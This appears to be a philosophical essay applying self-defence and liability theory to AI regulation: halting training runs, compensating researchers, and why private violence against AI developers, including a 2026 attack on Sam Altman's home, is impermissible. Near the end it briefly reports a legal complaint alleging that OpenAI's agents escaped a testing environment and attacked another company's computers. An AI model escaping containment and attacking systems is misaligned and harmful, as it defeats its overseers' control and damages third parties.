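A government that halts a training run would normally have to justify doing so as the lesser evil. Wilkinson (2007), in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, treats the state as a third party that protects its citizens from one another, and third parties don't have agent-relative permissions. Alexander wonders whether something like duress might apply to a country defending itself against weapons of mass destruction, in which case the special forces team might not need a justification. He doesn't develop the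 idea, and it would give governments an excuse that is dangerously easy to use.

### Why inform her and let her go?

Alexander also discusses what to do with attackers we have stopped without killing. If someone attacked because of an innocent mistake, we should tell him about it and let him go. If he acted under duress, we should remove the threat to him. If he is mentally ill and still dangerous, we can confine him until he recovers or stops being dangerous.

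A mistaken aggressor is dangerous because of what he believes, so the danger ends when he learns the truth. Since he was never liable and deserves no punishment, there is then no reason to hold him. A culpable aggressor knew the relevant facts all along, so Alexander and Ferzan would restrain him for as long as he intends to attack.

Information can also remove the need for force. In one version of the Russian roulette case, Deborah thinks all her guns are toys. Before shooting her, her victim has to consider telling her that they are real. If she almost certainly wouldn't believe him, and there is no time for anything else, he may still have an excuse for shooting.

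Telling a researcher about a danger doesn't infringe any of her rights, so it is the obvious thing to try first. It is less likely to work with her than with Deborah, because nobody can open up an AI model and show her the danger the way they could show Deborah the bullet. She may study all the evidence and still think, perhaps correctly, that the regulator is wrong.

Wilkinson discusses the similar case of people who are not to blame for catching a disease. If health officials credibly tell a man that he is infectious and how to avoid infecting others, and he refuses to cooperate, he becomes at least responsible for the threat he poses, and perhaps culpable. On Alexander's account, a warning makes someone culpable only if he believes it, so a regulator still needs a lesser-evil justification for stopping a researcher who sincerely rejects a warning about his work.

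### Halting a training run

Hana leads a training run that she sincerely believes is safe. A regulator thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. He has shown Hana his evidence, and she isn't convinced. He could order her to stop for three months while outside experts test the partly trained model, without anyone injuring or detaining her.

By the regulator's estimate, the run will cause 1,000 expected deaths if nobody interferes. He can't credit the halt with preventing all of them, because the experts may not find the problem. If the model is dangerous, he thinks they have a 20 percent chance of finding out why and fixing it. The expected number of deaths the halt would prevent is therefore

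0.0001 × 0.20 × 10,000,000 = 200.

The halt also does harm. Suppose the regulator expects 60 people to die because the halt delays medicines the model would have helped discover, and 40 because a less careful rival might get ahead. After subtracting these deaths, he still expects the halt to save 100 lives. Hana and her staff lose three months' work, and her investors lose money. The halt easily passes Alexander's test, which requires force to prevent more harm than it does. It probably passes the stricter test too, because a right not to have one's work interrupted is much weaker than a right not to be killed.

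The result depends heavily on the numbers, all of which are invented. If the experts' chance of success is below 10 percent, the halt causes more deaths than it prevents. If the chance of disaster is only 1 in 100,000, the halt prevents just 20 expected deaths, fewer than the delay to medicines would cause. And if everybody waits three months and learns nothing, the chance of success is close to zero, because the same danger returns when the run resumes.

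The regulator also has to consider milder measures. Suppose a two-week pause would give the experts a 15 percent chance of success and lead to 15 expected deaths. It would prevent 150 deaths, for a net saving of 135 lives. The three-month halt would prevent 50 more deaths but lead to 85 more. Alexander cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's condition that we shouldn't choose a more harmful defence unless the extra reduction in risk justifies the extra harm. So the regulator should order the two-week pause. If three months of testing would raise the chance of success to 40 percent, the longer halt would save 300 lives on balance and would be the better choice.

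A defender doesn't always have to use the mildest means possible. Wilkinson points out that nobody has to flee to Australia and change his identity to avoid using force against an attacker. Likewise, the regulator doesn't have to spend billions on a method that would be only slightly easier on Hana. But some philosophers think necessity also depends on what else the defender could do with the same resources. If another laboratory poses an equal danger and has asked the regulator to send his only team of experts, he could do just as much good there without overriding anyone's rights.

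If the halt is justified, is he required to order it? Many philosophers, including Alexander, think nobody has a duty to turn a trolley onto an innocent workman, even when doing so is permissible, because no one can be morally required to kill. That reason hardly applies to ordering the halt, which would stop some computers rather than kill someone.

### What Hana keeps

The regulator overrides Hana's right but doesn't remove it, so the government should arguably pay for her wasted computing time and her staff's wages, perhaps out of general taxation, since the halt protects the public. If she had been culpable, Ferzan's account would imply that nobody owed her anything. Fault can therefore greatly affect who pays for a halt, even when it doesn't affect whether the run should stop.

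Unlike a culpable aggressor, Hana can also insist that the regulator explain why her interests had to give way and why nothing milder would work. The regulator must also count what is lost by each of her 300 colleagues who thinks the run is safe.

Some developers will be slightly at fault. McMahan, Bazargan and Tadros have defended *combined justifications*, in which a person's liability justifies part of a harm and lesser-evil reasoning justifies the rest. If Hana had knowingly skipped a minor safety check, she might be liable to a one-week halt and be owed compensation only for any weeks beyond that.

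Whether she may resist is more controversial. In a version of the trolley case, the workman can stop the engineer from turning the trolley towards him only by throwing a grenade that would kill her. Quong thinks the workman may defend himself, at least if this doesn't prevent the five from being saved. McMahan thinks he may not kill the engineer, but may jam the switch by remote control, even though the five will then die. Helen Frowe argues that he may not do even that, because if morality requires the engineer to turn the trolley, it can't also permit the workman to stop her.

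Hana isn't about to lose her life, so she has a much weaker case than the workman. Even if McMahan is right that the workman may jam the switch, it doesn't follow that Hana may secretly move her training run abroad to save three months' work. Being owed compensation wouldn't show that she may resist the order either. People whose houses are in the way of a new road should be paid for them, but they may not fight off the demolition crew. Hana could still appeal against the order in court.

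### Do enormous stakes justify anything?

Many people who worry about AI fear extinction, which would kill 800 times as many people as Hana's disaster. If harming one innocent researcher had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it would prevent 8,000 deaths in expectation. It is hard to think of a harm to one person that could outweigh this. If lesser-evil reasoning works this way, there seems little point in telling the researcher that she isn't liable.

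One reply is that defensive harm has to be effective. A probability of one in a million is useful only if we can tell that the harm doesn't make things worse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 3 in a million chance that stopping a researcher will prevent extinction, and a 2 in a million chance that it will cause extinction because someone less careful takes over. The difference still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to know which is larger. Wilkinson notes that even ordinary public health measures may fail or backfire. The regulator's estimate for Hana's run is much easier to defend, because it depends on what particular experts can find in a particular model.

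The requirement to use less harmful means also protects these developers, though not always. Once the regulator has switched off Hana's computers, hurting her would add nothing to the halt, however many lives were at stake. But milder measures are often a little less effective. Alexander imagines a defender who has a 25 percent chance of stopping a deadly attack with his fists, 60 percent with a baseball bat, 90 percent with a gun and almost 100 percent with a grenade. He doesn't say which is necessary. If eight billion lives depended on the choice, each extra percentage point would save another 80 million lives in expectation, and the case for the grenade would be very strong. So enormous stakes weaken this protection whenever a harsher measure would work better.

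There are also limits on using people. We may not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. Wilkinson considers quarantining someone who isn't infectious, either to show the public that the state is serious or to draw out an infectious relative. This would also use the person, whereas isolating someone who is infectious stops the threat he poses. A government would likewise be using Hana if it ruined her career to frighten other researchers, but not if it halted her run. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, though some philosophers think it can be overridden when the alternative is horrific enough.

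The objection is therefore partly right. If harming an innocent person were the only way to save billions of lives, and we knew it would work, her right probably wouldn't protect her. Ferzan and Alexander have to accept this, but so does anyone who doesn't think rights are absolute. McMahan, who thinks liability doesn't require culpability, also accepts that averting a disaster might justify killing an innocent person who threatens nobody, though it would still wrong her. In more ordinary cases, an innocent researcher's right makes a difference, because the government has to show that the halt is likely to do much more good than harm, and then compensate her.

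### Does restraint require fault?

Ferzan's work on dangerous people suggests that some measures against AI developers should require fault, even though most such measures would not injure anyone. The law traditionally deals with dangerous people by punishing them for crimes or by confining them if they are mentally ill. Ferzan proposes a third option, which is to make some responsible people liable to preventive restrictions.

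The restrictions Ferzan has in mind can be severe. She illustrates them with British control orders, though she doesn't recommend copying them. The government used these orders against suspected terrorists from 2005 and later replaced them with a similar system. An order could limit where someone worked, whom he met, what he owned and when he left his house. Hana has neither the culpable state of mind nor the act that Ferzan requires, so the state couldn't use liability to justify banning her from the industry or forbidding her to see her colleagues. Ferzan contrasts her proposal with "pure prevention", under which the only question is whether it is fair to let people protect themselves, regardless of what the dangerous person has done.

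Quarantine is the clearest example of severe restraint without fault. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) compares it with keeping offenders locked up after they have served all the punishment they deserve. Both practices confine people who don't deserve it to protect the public, but quarantine attracts far less criticism. This may be because criminal courts must not impose more than a person deserves, whereas nobody seems to have defended a similar limit for public health. If AI regulation is more like public health than criminal justice, a regulator doesn't need to find Hana at fault before stopping her run.

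A rule that requires safety checks may not need a lesser-evil justification. Wilkinson discusses personal rights, such as freedom of movement, and sets aside property rights and the regulation of business. Most of us don't think a drug company has a right to sell an untested medicine, so an official who refuses to approve one doesn't override anybody's rights, however conscientious the company's chemists are. If nobody has a right to train a potentially dangerous model without safety checks, a rule requiring them doesn't override anybody's rights either. Hana would have a better complaint if she had followed all the existing rules and the government changed them halfway through her training run.

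A halt on all large training runs would raise a further problem, because some of them are probably safe. Wilkinson gives the example of quarantining a whole apartment block when only some of the residents are infected. The healthy residents threaten nobody, so self-defence can't justify confining them, even if officials can't tell who they are. If developers have a right to carry on, a general halt would similarly override the rights of people whose work endangers no one, and it would have to do enough good to justify that as well.

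## From liability to permissible defence

A government needs less justification to stop a culpable researcher than an innocent one. But whoever harms her must still show that the harm is proportionate and necessary, and must know enough about her to be entitled to act.

Suppose Leo, the culpable developer, sees a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people and goes ahead because he likes the work.

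### How much harm would be proportionate?

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor can stop Andy's attack only by throwing a grenade that will also injure Billy, a bystander. McMahan thinks Victor has to pass two tests. *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm he may do to Andy, who is liable, and may permit more harm than Andy threatens. *Wide proportionality* limits the harm he may do to Billy, who has kept all his rights, and permits that harm only if the good it does considerably outweighs it. A violent attack on Leo would have to pass both tests because it could easily injure his family, neighbours or colleagues, whereas a court order barring him from the project would not injure them.

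Even the narrow test is hard to apply to Leo. By his own estimate, he is imposing 10,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 1,000,000). Spread over eight billion people, that is a 1 in 800,000 risk to each person, whereas Deborah imposes a 1 in 120 risk on her victim. Alexander asks whether deadly force would be proportionate even against Deborah, but doesn't answer.

Philosophers commonly treat liability as a relation between one aggressor and one victim. On this view, Leo is liable to little more than mild restraint, because the risk to each potential victim is so small. The limit on the harm he is liable to is far higher if we add up the risks to all of them. Alexander and Ferzan add up risks when they judge how culpable someone is, so it would be awkward for them to refuse to do so when setting this limit.

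Outsiders may also think the risk is much greater than Leo does. Alexander raises a similar problem about Don, who is speeding to his golf game. Don knows he might hit another car but doesn't believe he could kill anyone. Suppose an onlooker can see that Don is as likely to cause a death as Deborah is. If killing Deborah would be proportionate, would killing Don be too?

Don is less culpable than Deborah, and Alexander sees no reason why the limit shouldn't depend on culpability. If it does, a protester who puts the chance of disaster at 90 percent can't use that figure to increase the harm Leo is liable to, because Leo is culpable only for the 1 percent risk he believes there is.

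### Why protect the culpable at all?

Alexander isn't sure that these limits should apply to culpable attackers. He imagines a woman who can stop her husband from slapping her around only by killing him. The usual view is that she must put up with the slapping, but Alexander asks why she should give up anything to spare a man who is culpably attacking her.

We let people protect their belongings with razor wire, electric fences and vicious dogs, provided they put up suitable warnings. A landowner may even be allowed to lie down on a path that a trespasser is driving along, and then use deadly force if the car doesn't stop, because the trespass now threatens his life. If he may turn a minor wrong into a deadly one and then use deadly force against it, it is odd that the woman may not use deadly force against the wrong she already faces. Alexander thinks theorists of self-defence owe her an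 explanation.

Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong argue that everybody has a *humanitarian right* to protection from serious harm when other people can provide it at modest cost. This right rests on urgent need, so even a murderer can't forfeit it. If a victim can defend herself almost as easily without killing her attacker, she violates his humanitarian right by killing him.

Alexander replies with the case of a woman who could fight off a rapist with her fists, which would be only slightly worse for her than using a gun. She reaches for the gun, and the rapist can now save his life only by shooting her. Firth and Quong suggest that people may use only minimal force to protect a right that is so easy to respect. Alexander doubts that they would tell the man to let himself be killed. His objection raises a good question about what the rapist may do, but it doesn't show that the woman was right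 to reach for the gun.

Firth and Quong's argument protects Leo better than it protects the rapist. The rapist's victim is struggling with him in the dark, while the people Leo endangers can complain to a regulator, support a lawsuit or vote, none of which is much of a burden for any one of them.

Alexander also suggests his own reason for keeping the limits. A defender can never be certain that his attacker is culpable, and the limits clearly make sense when the attacker is innocent. They might therefore protect every attacker, unless the defender could be extremely confident that the attacker is culpable.

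### Harm that wouldn't remove the danger

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has been slowly poisoning a man. He has already swallowed a lethal dose, and there is no antidote. She is fully culpable, but killing her would not save him.

Philosophers disagree about why the victim may not kill the poisoner in self-defence. *Internalists* think people are liable only to the least harmful means of averting a threat, so the poisoner isn't liable to defensive harm at all, and killing her would wrong her. Ferzan's later account is internalist because it makes necessity part of forfeiture. Standard *externalists* think liability depends on what the aggressor has done, so killing the poisoner wouldn't wrong her, though it would still be impermissible.

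Violence against Leo would be equally pointless if the danger remained afterwards. His laboratory could replace him, and if it closed, its rivals would carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments ban it, argues that the same is true of the industry's most senior people. If a chief executive tried to shut down his company's research, the owners would replace him. If the owners agreed with him, the researchers would move to other companies, which would also buy the chips. Yudkowsky thinks that only a ban covering every country would help, because a system built in one country could kill people in every other.

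The encyclopedia's firing squad case seems to provide a counterargument. Five riflemen are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner. Only one rifle has real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and killing any one of them will scare off the rest. It seems he may shoot a man whose rifle is harmless. Someone might argue that harming one replaceable developer could likewise frighten the others into stopping.

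But in the example we know that the other riflemen will run away and that the prisoner has no other means of escape, whereas nobody knows that AI researchers would stop if one of them were harmed. Their companies might hire guards, become more secretive and listen less to critics. Harming one developer to frighten others also uses him as a means, and McMahan has suggested that people may be liable to less harm when it is used this way than when it directly stops a threat they pose.

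Lawful measures can bind AI companies in ways that violence can't. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. A court has to decide whether these allegations are true. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would bind the company no matter who worked there. Regulation can bind all of a country's laboratories in the same way, and a treaty could extend the rules to their foreign rivals. Protest is one way to get governments to adopt such rules.

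All of these measures are slow, and they may fail. Necessity depends partly on the chances of success. If killing an attacker has a 90 percent chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10 percent chance, most people would call the killing necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70 percent chance, they may no longer think so. So a more harmful option can still be necessary when a lawful campaign is available but will probably fail. But the more harmful option has to offer a much better chance of removing the danger. Violence against individual developers doesn't offer that, and doubts about lawful measures are not evidence that it would.

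Someone also can't make violence necessary by throwing away his other options. If a man destroys his Taser during an attack and then shoots his attacker because he no longer has it, it is doubtful that the shooting was necessary. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks the defender's earlier choices don't count when the attacker is culpable, but even on his view a person has to use the milder means he still has. For an opponent of AI, those include trying to influence a regulator, even if he has never tried before.

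### Two pairs of twins

So far we have assumed that we know what Leo believes. A real defender has to guess, and Alexander uses two pairs of twins to show how much this matters.

Two pairs of twins are out to kill the same man. Pixie and Trixie are innocent, because a source they find credible has told them that he is a terrorist and that they must kill him on sight to prevent a disaster. Dina and Dana want to kill him only because they hate him. A stranger knows all this but doesn't know what any of the twins look like. He sees one pair walking towards the man with guns drawn, and thinks it equally likely to be either pair. The stranger can shoot both twins or do nothing.

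If the twins are Dina and Dana, the stranger may shoot. If they are Pixie and Trixie, he would be killing two innocent people to save one, which Alexander thinks is arguably unjustifiable. If any chance of innocence were enough to protect the twins, we would have to treat every attacker as innocent, since there is always some chance. Alexander thinks the stranger must be more than 50 percent confident that they are culpable, because otherwise he doesn't believe it. But Alexander doesn't say what the stranger should do, or whether the required confidence is just over 50 percent or proof beyond reasonable doubt. He says that almost every theorist of self-defence has ignored the question of how confident a defender must be.

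One way to approach it is to count the innocent people who can be expected to die. Let *p* be the probability that the twins are culpable. Shooting them kills 2(1 − *p*) innocent people on average, and doing nothing kills one, so shooting comes out ahead whenever *p* is above 50 percent. But most people think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one. If it is *k* times as bad, the stranger may shoot only if

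2*k*(1 − *p*) < 1.

When *k* is 5, he has to be more than 90 percent sure that the twins are culpable.

With a single attacker and *k* equal to 1, any chance that she was culpable would favour the victim. This matches Alexander and Ferzan's brief answer in *Crime and Culpability* that someone in doubt should intervene, if at all, only on the victim's side. Their answer seems too permissive if killing is worse than letting die.

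The stranger knows that the twins are about to kill someone. An outsider usually doesn't know whether an AI developer's work will kill anyone, and he also knows less about her state of mind. To conclude that she is culpable, he would have to be confident that she thinks her model might cause a disaster, that she thinks her own work adds to the danger, and that nothing she believes would, if true, justify that work.

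Suppose he has read an interview in which she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. This is good evidence about the first belief but weak evidence about the others. He might be 90 percent sure of the first, 50 percent sure of the second if the first is true, and 30 percent sure of the third if the other two are true. He should then be only 13.5 percent confident that she is culpable (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3), which is far below the lowest level that Alexander considers.

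The numbers are invented, but the last one should be low for most developers who talk about the danger, because they commonly say they are making AI safer than their rivals would. A developer gambling with other people's lives and one trying to save them may give the same interviews and do the same work, just as Alexander's golfer and hospital driver look the same to someone at the roadside.

A court is in a much better position to find out, because it can demand a company's emails, question people under oath and let the accused answer.

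### Who may act, and when?

On Ferzan's and Alexander's accounts, third parties may help defend people against a culpable aggressor. Alexander also drops the requirement that the threat be imminent. Together, these claims might seem to let any member of the public use force against a developer years before her work could hurt anyone.

The law of self-defence is much narrower. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person must believe that force is immediately necessary to protect himself against unlawful force on the present occasion, and a similar rule covers the defence of others. Many legal systems require that an attack be imminent. A developer writing code isn't using unlawful force, and a catastrophe that might happen in a few years isn't an attack on the present occasion. Someone who injured her to prevent it could not successfully claim self-defence, however certain he was about the danger.

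Someone who agrees with Alexander about morality can still support the legal rule. When an attack is far off, there is usually time to go to the police or a court. The law also has to apply to people who are wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* reports that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its critics, arguing that AI could cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. A law that let people act on their own forecasts would have to let these supporters do so too.

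Yudkowsky gives another reason for leaving force to the state. When a state works well, its force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying those rules, whereas nobody can avoid violence from strangers who each decide whom to attack. Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and as a last resort to destroy an illegal data centre, but he wants everyone to know the rules beforehand so that governments never have to destroy one.

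States can also be unjust, or refuse to act when they should, and neither Ferzan's nor Alexander's theory restricts defence to officials. But a government's failure to regulate AI doesn't give a private citizen knowledge of what a developer believes, or any means of stopping all the other laboratories.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, injuring no one, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and other crimes (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. By July, he faced both state and federal charges, and a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

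Prominent people who fear that AI could kill everyone condemned the attack. Between them, they argued that such violence is wrong in itself and that it doesn't work.

Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective," and he makes the separate claim that nothing hurts a cause more. He explains that people who worry about AI often stress the second claim because it is less obvious than the first, which nearly everybody already accepts. Critics have treated this emphasis as proof that those people would support violence if it worked, which he considers absurd.

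Yudkowsky mostly argues that violence would fail, because this argument should also persuade people who aren't moved by the moral one. He thinks other people would carry on the work, and that violence loses a movement the sympathy of politicians and the public.

The AI researcher David Krueger also focuses on the consequences. He expects violence to discredit the people who warn about AI and to give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It could also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. He cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan suggesting that nonviolent movements are generally more successful. He admits they studied campaigns for independence or a change of regime, so it is unclear how well their findings apply to a campaign about one technology. Krueger counts attacks on property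 as violence too, because they can escalate and because they can hurt people.

On a fault-based account, the claim that violence doesn't work is a moral objection, because it is wrong to harm someone when the harm protects nobody. But if this were the only objection, a man who convinced himself that his own attack would be the exception would have no reason left to hold back. The other conditions would still apply, and he would be guessing at his target's beliefs, endangering innocent people, and ignoring milder measures.

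Someone can believe that AI is enormously dangerous without believing that hurting a particular person would reduce the danger. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who runs an organisation that warns about superintelligence, as saying that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". He also collects many examples of some AI supporters arguing the opposite, that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would resort to violence, so people who claim to expect this but condemn violence must be insincere.

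Someone might still want to make a stand even if it achieved nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Wayne, who is surrounded by killers and could shoot one or two of them, though the rest would almost certainly kill him anyway. Many people think he is permitted to shoot, and Daniel Statman's explanation is that Wayne would be defending his honour. But Wayne knows that these men are trying to kill him, and he has no other way to resist. An opponent of AI doesn't know this about a developer, and can make a stand by joining a protest.

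Private violence against AI developers does not meet the conditions for permissible defence, and this is true even if the developer is culpable.
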